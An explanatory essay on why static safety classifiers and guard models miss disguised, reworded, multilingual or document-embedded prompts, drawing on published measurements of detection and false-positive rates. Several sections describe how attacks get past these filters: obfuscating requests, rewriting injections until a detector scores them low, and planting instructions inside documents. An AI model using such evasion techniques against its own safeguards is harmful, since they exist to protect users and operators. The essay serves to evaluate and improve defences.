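# Why static classifiers struggle with open-ended prompts

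## How a static classifier screens prompts

A static classifier is a trained filter whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) and list of labels stay fixed between releases. Companies that offer chatbots use these filters to check each prompt before it reaches the language model and block those that appear to break company policy. Some companies also screen the replies. A separate model that does this screening is called a guard model. Websites were already using classifiers to moderate comments before companies applied them to chatbots. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) first considered using those moderation tools to protect AI assistants, but found them inadequate because each tool enforced one fixed policy, ran on a small model and did not distinguish a user's prompts from an assistant's replies.

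*Classifier-based vs. LLM-driven guardrails* (2026) summarises the case against static classifiers. It is a blog post of 28 January by a product marketing manager at F5, a security and networking company. F5 describes classifiers as fast, predictable and inexpensive to run at scale, and as accurate on well-defined risks such as known kinds of toxic language, common formats of personal data, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model reads) that match a known signature. They work best where patterns are stable and definitions narrow. But F5 argues that because they depend on earlier examples, they "struggle with edge cases like novel phrasing, obfuscation, or prompt chaining". Obfuscation means changing the form of a request so that the filter misses it but the model can still interpret it, and prompt chaining means spreading a request over several messages. F5 adds that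 wider coverage usually takes retraining or relabelling, which lets new threats outpace the classifier, and that turning complex business or legal policies into fixed labels is often impractical.

F5's post recommends guardrails that use large language models to judge prompts in context, with classifiers kept as one layer of a combined defence. F5 sells such guardrails and promotes its product, F5 AI Guardrails, at the end of the post. The post contains no measurements, so its claims need support from elsewhere. Particular care is needed with its description of classifiers' limitations as "structural", which implies that better data or a bigger classifier would not remove them.

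### One prompt, from text to verdict

A bank might let its chat assistant give general information about saving and investing but not recommend an investment to an individual customer. If a customer types, "I'm 58 and have £40,000 saved. Should I put it in your global equity fund?", a direct answer would be a personal recommendation, so the filter should block the prompt. It should allow "What is an equity fund?"

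The filter first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a number for each in a fixed vocabulary. A neural network converts each number into a list of values and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's values based on the tokens around it, so "fund" beside "should I" and "£40,000" ends up with different values than "fund" in a request for a definition. The last step reduces the values to a single score between 0 and 1. If the bank has set the threshold for blocking at 0.70, the filter blocks a message that scores 0.83, and the assistant never receives it. A vaguer version of the same question might score 0.64 and pass, just as a prompt that scored 0.01 would.

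Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small classifier that screens for prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. It has 86 million parameters in its core network and two labels, benign and malicious. In Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. Classification is fast, taking about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip, or 19 milliseconds for a version with 22 million parameters.

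Other filters return a score for each kind of harm. The model described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide has thirteen categories. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags only violence. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. None of the categories covers investment advice, so the bank could not enforce its rule with this model, however accurate the scores, and would have to train its own classifier.

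### How labelled examples set the weights

To do that, the bank would collect prompts and have someone mark each one as permitted or violating. Training compares the network's score for an example with its label. A common measure of the error is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the score, and y is 1 for a violating prompt and 0 for a permitted one. A violating prompt adds about 0.1 to the loss if it scores 0.9 and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of batches. The network learns whatever separates the violating examples from the permitted ones, without anyone writing a rule about recommendations. As Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed*, it can rely on incidental cues if they separate the examples well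 enough.

The examples therefore matter a great deal, and they vary in number and quality. Inan and colleagues used 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house red team (specialists who probe systems for weaknesses). Of the prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations, trained on 60,361 records that a panel of language models had labelled and another 106,978 for which a bigger model supplied probabilities. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

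Changing a classifier's training data can change its behaviour considerably. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes an earlier moderation model that had learned a bias against certain demographic groups. Its developers added 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same insulting template to either a group or an object such as a blanket. The model's average precision on hateful content, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

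### Error rates and the threshold

A filter's false negative rate is the share of violating prompts it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of permitted prompts it blocks. The detection rate, or recall, is 100% minus the false negative rate. Some permitted prompts score higher than some violating ones, so no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Raising the threshold blocks fewer permitted prompts but lets more violating ones through.

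Operators often set a classifier's threshold by first deciding what share of permitted prompts they can tolerate blocking by mistake. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which the operator scores a set of permitted prompts and chooses the threshold that only the tolerated share exceeds. With 1,000 such prompts and a limit of 1%, ten may score above the threshold.

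Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests, as the results for Iris Content Guard show. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flags 11.6% of safe requests. When Ovalle and colleagues raised the threshold until it flagged no more than 10% of safe requests, it caught 88.6% of harmful ones. At a limit of 5%, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall and only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Their test deliberately includes grey-area requests, both harmless and harmful, so ordinary traffic may be easier to classify. Still, the violations missed by raising the threshold are always the ones the filter had flagged with the least confidence.

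Overall measures of quality can hide how poorly a classifier performs at a low false positive rate. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Meta's private benchmark, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and its successor caught 97.5%, yet their AUCs differed only slightly, at 0.987 and 0.998. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in the training loss. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that, across several families of detector, the best at ranking prompts were not always the best under strict limits on false positives.

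### Why a 1% error rate is high

Permitted prompts far outnumber violations in most services, so even a small false positive rate blocks many permitted prompts. For example, a filter might screen 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 break the policy, and catch 950 of the violations. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also block 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted prompts, so only 950 of its 10,940 blocks, about 9%, would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it would block 999 permitted prompts, and about 49% of its blocks would be correct.

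Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out this problem for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. His argument rests on Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of prompts that violate the policy, R the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is tiny too. Axelsson assumed 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

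Chatbot traffic can be nearly as lopsided. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These messages call for care rather than a block, but their rarity creates the same problem for a detector. With the detection rate from the example above and a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

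Operators therefore set high thresholds and accept that borderline violations will pass. If the bank's filter rejected one in a hundred ordinary questions about mortgages and lost cards, it would annoy far more customers than it stopped from seeking advice. The example favors the filter by assuming that it still catches 950 violations after the operator raises the threshold. Usually some of those would score below the new threshold and pass.

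A threshold may not keep the false positive rate it was set for when the traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a clean set of written instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those prompts, depending on which language model it was protecting. When the researchers instead set thresholds on real prompts for a 1% false positive rate, none of the detectors that read the language model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection across twelve families of jailbreak. An ordinary text classifier reads different inputs, so these detection figures do not carry over directly, but an operator sets its threshold in the same way. Even a small rise in the false positive rate can add many false alarms. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with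 a 1% false positive rate sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts, and at 1.5% it sends 750.

### What "static" can mean

People may call a classifier static because its weights are frozen, its label set is fixed, or its window of text is fixed. A classifier can have any one of these properties without the others.

The filter's weights are frozen, so it does not learn from the prompts it screens. The moderation model that OpenAI described in June 2026 is a snapshot from 26 September 2024, and the published test results date from that release. Freezing the weights keeps scores comparable over time, so a given threshold keeps its meaning. OpenAI warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. The operator can also change the threshold at any time without changing the weights. Large language models normally run with frozen weights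 too, including LLM judges, which read a written policy at run time, so freezing alone cannot explain a difference between LLM judges and static classifiers.

A fixed label set limits what the filter can report. Iris Content Guard scores fourteen harm categories separately, and adding a fifteenth would require new examples and more training. Llama Guard instead takes the list of categories, with descriptions, as part of its input. During training, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from the list, and when they removed the one an example violated, they changed the example's label to "safe". They did this so that the model would learn to classify using only the categories listed in its input. An operator can therefore give it a new list without retraining it, though it may classify less accurately when a category is unfamiliar.

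A filter's window is the text it can read at once. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. That works if one segment contains the whole violation. Iris Content Guard was trained on windows of up to 32,000 tokens and scores each message with the earlier conversation as context. Ovalle and colleagues tested it on conversations four times that long and found no loss of quality, so a short window is a design choice rather than a limit of all classifiers. The operator also decides what text to send, and even a filter with a long window reads only the newest message if the operator sends nothing else.

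Classifiers and language models overlap, because many guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, for screening. Lek and colleagues explain that such guards predict the verdict as the next word, and the ones they tested have between 0.6 billion and 27 billion parameters. Llama Guard started as a general model with 7 billion parameters, and its score is the probability it assigns to the first word of its verdict. To make Iris Content Guard, Ovalle and colleagues took a 32-layer language model, kept the first 18 layers and replaced the part that writes text with two components that produce scores. Simple probes had predicted violations better from layer 18 than from the last layer. The resulting model has 28.7 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. It works as a static classifier even though it was built from a language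 model, because it reads no policy and writes no text.

F5 counts small language models among its classifiers, so its two categories differ in size, training data, access to a written policy, and how much of the conversation the filter reads. These properties can change independently. If the bank replaced its classifier with a large language model but still sent it only the newest message, the new filter would be no more likely than the old one to detect a recommendation that a customer had elicited over six messages.

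## Unfamiliar wording

Developers usually measure a filter's error rates on prompts from the same sources as its training data. In use, the filter receives prompts from other people, who word things differently. Researchers call such a difference between the training prompts and later ones distribution shift. If the bank trained its filter on questions its staff made up, it could measure a 2% error rate on more staff questions and still know little about how the filter handles messages from worried customers typing on their phones.

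### What a low error rate guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a low error rate on old data limits the error on new data. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Their result covers every classifier h in the set that a training method could produce:

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d + λ

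Here ε is the share of prompts that h classifies wrongly, so the first term on the right is the bank's 2%.

The second term depends on the distance d between the old and new prompts. Any two filters that the training method could have produced disagree on some fraction of the old prompts and some fraction of the new ones. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any such pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. For example, one filter might react to the word "recommend" and another to a request for personal advice. If staff always used the word when they wrote such a request, the two filters would agree on every staff question, and the bank would have no reason in its data to prefer either. If the filters then disagreed on 30% of customers' messages, d would be at least 0.6.

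The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on old and new prompts that any single filter in the set could achieve. It is large when no filter in the set is accurate on both. That would happen if the bank began prohibiting a question it used to permit, or if the right verdict on a customer's message depended on earlier messages that the filter never receives.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best single filter for both sets of prompts. On new prompts, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often on new prompts than on old ones, and on old prompts they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h on new prompts is therefore at most its error on old prompts, plus ½ d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on the two sets.

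With an old error of 2%, a distance of 0.6 and a λ of 1%, the filter could be wrong on up to 33% of customers' messages, though the true error might still be 2%. An operator can estimate the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The better this classifier separates them, the larger the distance. Estimating λ requires labelled examples of the new prompts.

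Even a low upper bound on the error rate would not guarantee that the filter catches violations, because the error rate counts every error equally. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 prompts break the policy, a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.1%.

All of this applies to filters of any size, whether or not their weights are frozen. Freezing matters only because the filter h stays the same while new prompts move away from the ones it was trained on. Retraining on examples of the new prompts adds them to the training data.

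### Alarming words

A filter that reacts to the word "recommend" rather than to the request itself has learned a shortcut, a cue that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose nearly all the bank's violating examples contain "should I" or "recommend", and few of the permitted ones do. A network that relies only on those words already has a low training loss, so further training changes it little.

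This shortcut causes errors in both directions. A customer who writes "I'm 58 with £40,000 in my current account. What would you do in my place?" is asking for a personal recommendation in plain words, but the message might score 0.12 and pass. "Should I bring my passport when I open an account?" might score 0.81, above the bank's threshold of 0.70, and the filter would block it. No threshold fixes both errors, because the harmless message scores higher. The bank would need examples in which the wording doesn't predict the label. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), many artificial safety datasets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, and guards that rely too much on keywords block too many harmless requests as a result.

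Researchers test for this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are typical of prompt injections. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran three small injection detectors on it, with each detector's threshold set so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, and the 22-million-parameter version flagged 13%.

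Larger guards do much better on the same set. Lek and colleagues found that ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of those with three trigger words. The worst guard they tested, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The comparison is loose because these guards screen mainly for harmful content and may never have relied much on injection vocabulary. Biswas's thresholds were also very low, at 0.028 or less.

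Guards that screen replies can learn a different shortcut. Developers often generate the training examples with language models that refuse harmful requests, so refusal wording tends to appear in examples labelled "safe". *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests nine guard models from six families and finds that refusal wording shifts their verdicts towards "safe", with fuller refusals shifting them more. This fault comes from how developers built the training data, and freezing the guard only preserves it. The researchers weakened the effect by masking a small set of components inside the guard, without retraining the whole model.

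The most direct way to test how much a filter depends on wording is to rephrase a text without changing its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests six guard models this way, ranging from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Rephrasing reversed 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, depending on the guard, but less than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts. Several of the higher rates are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the unsafe group contained few texts. Some of the original verdicts may also have been wrong.

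More recent guards are less sensitive to rewording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that rewording English instructions changed the verdicts of guards for AI agents no more than random variation did. Across six kinds of rewording, only one guard caught fewer violations, and its detection rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. False positive rates changed more, by up to 4.8 points when the phrasing was polite and wordy. These guards also have frozen weights, so freezing a filter doesn't necessarily make it sensitive to ordinary paraphrase.

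### Prompts from new sources

Prompts from a new source can differ in topic, format and type of attack as well as in phrasing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of such differences with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. He trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of a language model as it processed each prompt. In the usual test, which trains on part of every dataset and tests on the rest, the AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when he left one dataset out of training and tested the classifier on it, repeating this for each dataset. Across four language models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

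The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. When the classifier was trained without any examples from the dataset being tested, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A classifier built on one language model caught 98.9% of an unseen set of attacks on AI agents, while one built the same way on a smaller model caught none. An operator could not have predicted either result from the usual test, where every model scored above 0.99.

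Fomin found shortcuts in the attack classifier but does not claim that they cause the gap. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that reveals a prompt's source also reveals its label. A separate classifier could identify the source correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin examined the 50 features with the most weight in the attack classifier and counted a feature as a shortcut if it lost at least half its weight, or changed sign, when he removed one dataset. By that standard, 28% were shortcuts on one language model and 44% on another. But deleting the 14 shortcuts on the first model changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them.

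He also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the signals that identify a dataset, and none closed the gap. This partly supports F5's view that the weakness is structural, since neither a larger model nor a cleverer training method removed it. Yet the classifiers did well on almost every source once their training data included part of it. They had lacked examples, which an operator can supply only after a new kind of prompt has appeared.

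Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a much larger drop. He tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young suggests it may be the better choice where operators expect new attacks.

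The two sets differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as in novelty. Young wanted the guard to refuse 135 of the 145 new prompts, but about 500 of the public ones are harmless. A guard that rarely blocks anything therefore gets many public prompts right and nearly all the new ones wrong, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught. The figures are ranges because he does not report results on the ten harmless new prompts separately.

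| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains under this check. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets, so the mix of prompts explains its whole decline. Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly blocked 34% of harmless ones. Its small gap reflects mediocre results on both sets more than an ability to handle new attacks.

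Qwen3Guard's drop still has several possible causes. The new prompts may simply be harder. Most of the public prompts ask outright for something harmful, whereas Young wrote the new ones to sound like research, business or customer service, in styles he expected to work. Some of the labels are also disputable. One prompt labelled an attack comes from a customer who asks for a late refund because her grandmother has died. Granting it might break a shop's rules, but "safe" is a reasonable label from a general guard that wasn't given those rules. Finally, Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, which would inflate its score on them. Young raises this possibility and accepts that he cannot prove it. Fomin comes closer to isolating the effect of novelty, because he compares results on the same source with and without examples from it in training.

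### Near-certain misses

An operator might hope that a filter would at least be unsure about unfamiliar prompts, giving them middling scores that a person could review. Biswas tested this by running the three injection detectors, with their thresholds unchanged, on five sets of prompts, including the dataset of direct injections that he had used to set the thresholds. NotInject contains no attacks. On the other four sets, the detectors missed the following shares of attacks:

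| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (the baseline) | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful instructions inside documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Harmless-looking instructions inside documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |

The instructions in the third row contain no harmful request but make the model depart from its task, for example by answering in another language. An LLM judge that Biswas tested also did worst on these instructions.

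The shift does not fully explain why false negative rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors already missed more than half of the baseline attacks, and they did best on jailbreaks, which Biswas thinks are close to their training data. He also trained a classifier to tell the baseline attacks from each of the other kinds, and it separated all of them almost perfectly, including jailbreaks. That separation would put the distance d near its maximum of 2, where the bound permits any error rate. The bound therefore explains why an operator has no guarantee, but the operator cannot use it to predict which new prompts will cause trouble.

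To measure how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, Biswas defines severity as

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

where p is the score, read as the probability of an attack. A severity near 1 means that the detector rated the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, S was between 0.99 and 1.00.

Much of this follows from the definition. A missed attack has a score below the threshold t, so S is greater than 1 − t. Biswas's thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, which puts S above 0.97 whatever the detector does. He acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below the threshold in most cases. Sending middling scores to a human reviewer still would not have caught them.

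Calibration error, the usual check on a detector's confidence, does not reveal such misses. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, one in five of the prompts it scores at 0.2 is an attack. To measure calibration error, researchers group prompts by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of attacks, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If m of N prompts are attacks that the detector scored at no more than a tiny number e, each of these misses has a severity of at least 1 − e. But each prompt has a weight of 1/N in the average and can add a gap of at most 1, so together the misses add at most m/N to the calibration error. As the number of harmless prompts grows, m/N approaches zero, while the severity of the misses does not change.

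Biswas found a case of this in the larger Prompt Guard 2. On harmful instructions inside documents, its calibration error was 0.062, which looks good. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, because their average score was only 0.093. Only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so even an error that large adds only about 0.065 to the overall figure. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed at least four-fifths of the attacks.

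The error on attacks alone is not a fair test of calibration, though. If ten attacks were indistinguishable from 990 harmless documents, a perfectly calibrated detector would score all 1,000 at 0.01, and its error on the attacks would be 0.99. Operators can conclude only that a detector may be well calibrated over all prompts and still miss nearly every attack.

Biswas next tested whether the detectors respond to the requested action or to the instruction being planted in a document. He took harmful and harmless-looking instructions and scored each one alone and then inside a document. A detector that recognised injections should give the planted versions higher scores.

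| Average score | Alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, harmless-looking | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI-v2, harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), harmless-looking | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |

Planting an instruction barely changed Prompt Guard 2's scores, which rose mainly when the wording was harmful. Biswas concludes that the detectors react to content and not to structure. That describes Prompt Guard 2 fairly well, although that model gave everything low scores. ProtectAI-v2, however, scored the harmless-looking instructions higher than the harmful ones when they stood alone and much lower once they were inside a document. Length did not explain the drop, since an instruction averaged 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary document text around it and 0.600 with meaningless padding of the same length. Biswas describes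 this experiment as exploratory, and he always put the planted instruction at the end of the document.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed these detectors. When Biswas reset it to flag 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed at least 98% of the planted instructions, because harmless documents often scored higher than attacks. About two in five of the planted instructions worked on the two language models he tried, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

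Deliberate rewording made detectors miss more attacks. Biswas used a language model to rewrite 91 injections as unremarkable prose, choosing among versions by the detector's score. The larger Prompt Guard 2 then missed 99% of them, up from 59%, and ProtectAI-v2 missed 87%, up from 65%. The rewritten attacks also worked less often, with their success rate on one of the language models falling from 38.5% to between 15% and 20%.

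### Many kinds of harm in one model

A filter may also do badly because its developers use a single model to detect too many kinds of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that different kinds of harm need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and that one model trained on all of them learns them less well than separate models would. The paper calls this task interference. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, but the text may contain nothing that looks hateful or violent.

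To test the idea, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets, relabelled under one list of fifteen harm categories. Three language models labelled each conversation, and human annotators settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. Mo and colleagues then compared single guard models, fine-tuned on this data, with RouteGuard, a system in which one model selects which of five small specialist models should examine a conversation.

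On conversations from familiar sources, the specialists made little difference overall. RouteGuard scored 72.2 on identifying the category of harm, and the best single model scored 71.8. These are F1 scores, which combine missed and false labels into one measure where 100 is perfect. The gains were concentrated in a few areas. Among models with 0.6 billion parameters, the agent safety specialist scored 94.4 and the single model 80.6, and the physical harm specialist led by 5.5 points. The single model was a point ahead on non-violent misconduct. At 8 billion parameters, the single model also did better on social risks such as hate speech and misinformation. Interference therefore seems real for agent safety, but these results do not show that one model cannot handle many boundaries at once.

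Tehabsim and colleagues found a sharper trade-off in a detector that compares a language model's internal signals for each prompt with those for a set of reference examples. They replaced a quarter of the malicious examples with prompts modelled on one family of jailbreaks that the detector was missing. With the language model Vicuna, detection of that family rose from 1% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 56% to 49%. With Mistral, detection of the target family also fell, from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to about 10%.

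Unfamiliar sources lowered the GuardZoo models' scores far more than interference did. Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets out of training. On those two, the best single model's F1 score fell from 71.8 to 23.1, and RouteGuard's fell from 72.2 to 53.0. Inconsistent category definitions cannot explain the drop, because the researchers had relabelled every dataset the same way, though the mix of harms may differ between sources. Specialists helped here, but so did the choice of starting model. A single guard fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3 scored 46.4.

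Mo and colleagues also added the five areas of harm one at a time, as an operator might when new threats appear. Single models fine-tuned on each new area became worse at identifying categories overall. RouteGuard kept more of its performance because the researchers froze its existing specialists, trained a new one for each area, and updated only the model that chooses between them.

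## Disguised text

A filter can learn from better examples to recognise a request made in plain words, such as a customer asking "What would you do in my place?" With obfuscated text, the filter and the language model receive the same characters, but the model recovers a meaning that the filter misses. This can happen unintentionally. If a customer asks the bank's assistant for investment advice in Tamil, a filter trained mostly on English examples may pass a question that the assistant understands and answers. Someone trying to evade the filter looks for such mismatches deliberately.

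A disguise is useful to an attacker only if the model can still do the task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how much two attacks impair the model in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Both attacks scatter a request through a longer text and have the model disguise its answer. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly with no disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that impair the model less.

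### Broken words and small filters

Tokenisation is one source of the mismatch. A common word usually forms a single token that appeared many times in the filter's training data. Changing a few characters can break the word into short fragments that rarely or never appeared together in that data. The language model's tokeniser may split the word just as badly, but the model has trained on far more text, including misspellings and encodings, and can often identify the word from its pieces. It may also recognise ciphers, abbreviations and allusions that a small filter does not.

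Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested guards on disguised Russian text. They took 345 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones on matching topics and altered each in eight ways. Seven of these change characters or letter case, and the eighth rewrites the request informally. Some of the results were:

| Guard model | Harmful requests missed, plain | Harmful requests missed, altered | Harmless requests blocked, altered |
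|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 9% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 24% |

Within each family, larger guards missed fewer altered requests, but they were not always less affected by the alterations. Altering the text raised the miss rate of every Qwen3Guard model by 7 to 9 percentage points. In the YuFeng family, it raised the small model's miss rate by 19 points and the large model's by 11. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which was trained on five of the eight alterations, missed fewer altered requests than guards more than ten times its size, but it also blocked more harmless ones than most of them. Its developers wrote the test and used it during development, which favours their guard.

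Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests when they were disguised, but it also blocked nearly a quarter of the disguised harmless ones. It may be reacting to how strange the text looks without decoding its meaning.

### Languages the filter barely knows

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) compares guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 replies in three parts. For the first, annotators corrected machine translations of prompts and replies from existing English tests. Native speakers wrote the second, about local topics such as festivals and public figures. The third contains requests for content promoting things people in a given country should not do, such as breaking a local taboo. Every item has an English version, so a difference in score reflects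 the language rather than the request.

Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones, and a perfect score is 100. When the text was not in English, scores on prompts fell by an average of 5.7, 6.1 and 5.4 points on the three parts, and scores on replies fell by similar amounts. Tamil and Burmese were hardest. On the translated prompts, small guards usually lost more points than larger ones from the same family. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 fell from 90.1 to 81.6, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 93.9 to 90.4. GPT-4o, a general language model used as a judge, fell only from 94.9 to 92.3.

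Scores on the third part were about 36 points lower than on the translated prompts, in English as well as in the regional languages, so language was not the main difficulty. Some of the drop may come from the measure, which tends to fall when harmful items are rarer, and counting ambiguous prompts as safe made them rarer. Missing knowledge also contributed. When the researchers told three general models to consider local norms, the one pretrained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text gained 7.3 points in the regional languages, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 and Llama 3.3 lost 2.7.

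A guard can also fail in an unfamiliar language by blocking too much. An early version of the guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* trained on translations of harmful prompts only, and it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It was almost certain that a Chinese sentence about nice weather was unsafe. The developers then translated harmful and harmless prompts together into 46 languages. On their own test set, the released guards still made these errors:

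| Language group | Harmful share of training examples | Harmless prompts blocked (0.8B / 4B) | Harmful prompts missed (0.8B / 4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% / 12.7% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% / 17.6% | 1.4% / 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% / 17.8% | 2.0% / 2.6% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% / 60.7% | 5.8% / 9.3% |
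| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% / 52.6% | 8.7% / 12.0% |

Indic and Southeast Asian languages lag at both sizes, which the developers take as a sign of sparse training data. They also cite the low share of harmful examples in these languages. But the other non-English groups have even lower shares and much better results. The quantity of data isn't an obvious cause either, since the average Indic language makes up about 1.3% of the dataset, the same as the average European or Semitic language. The translations may have been worse, or the base model may have been weaker in these languages, but the paper includes no test of either explanation.

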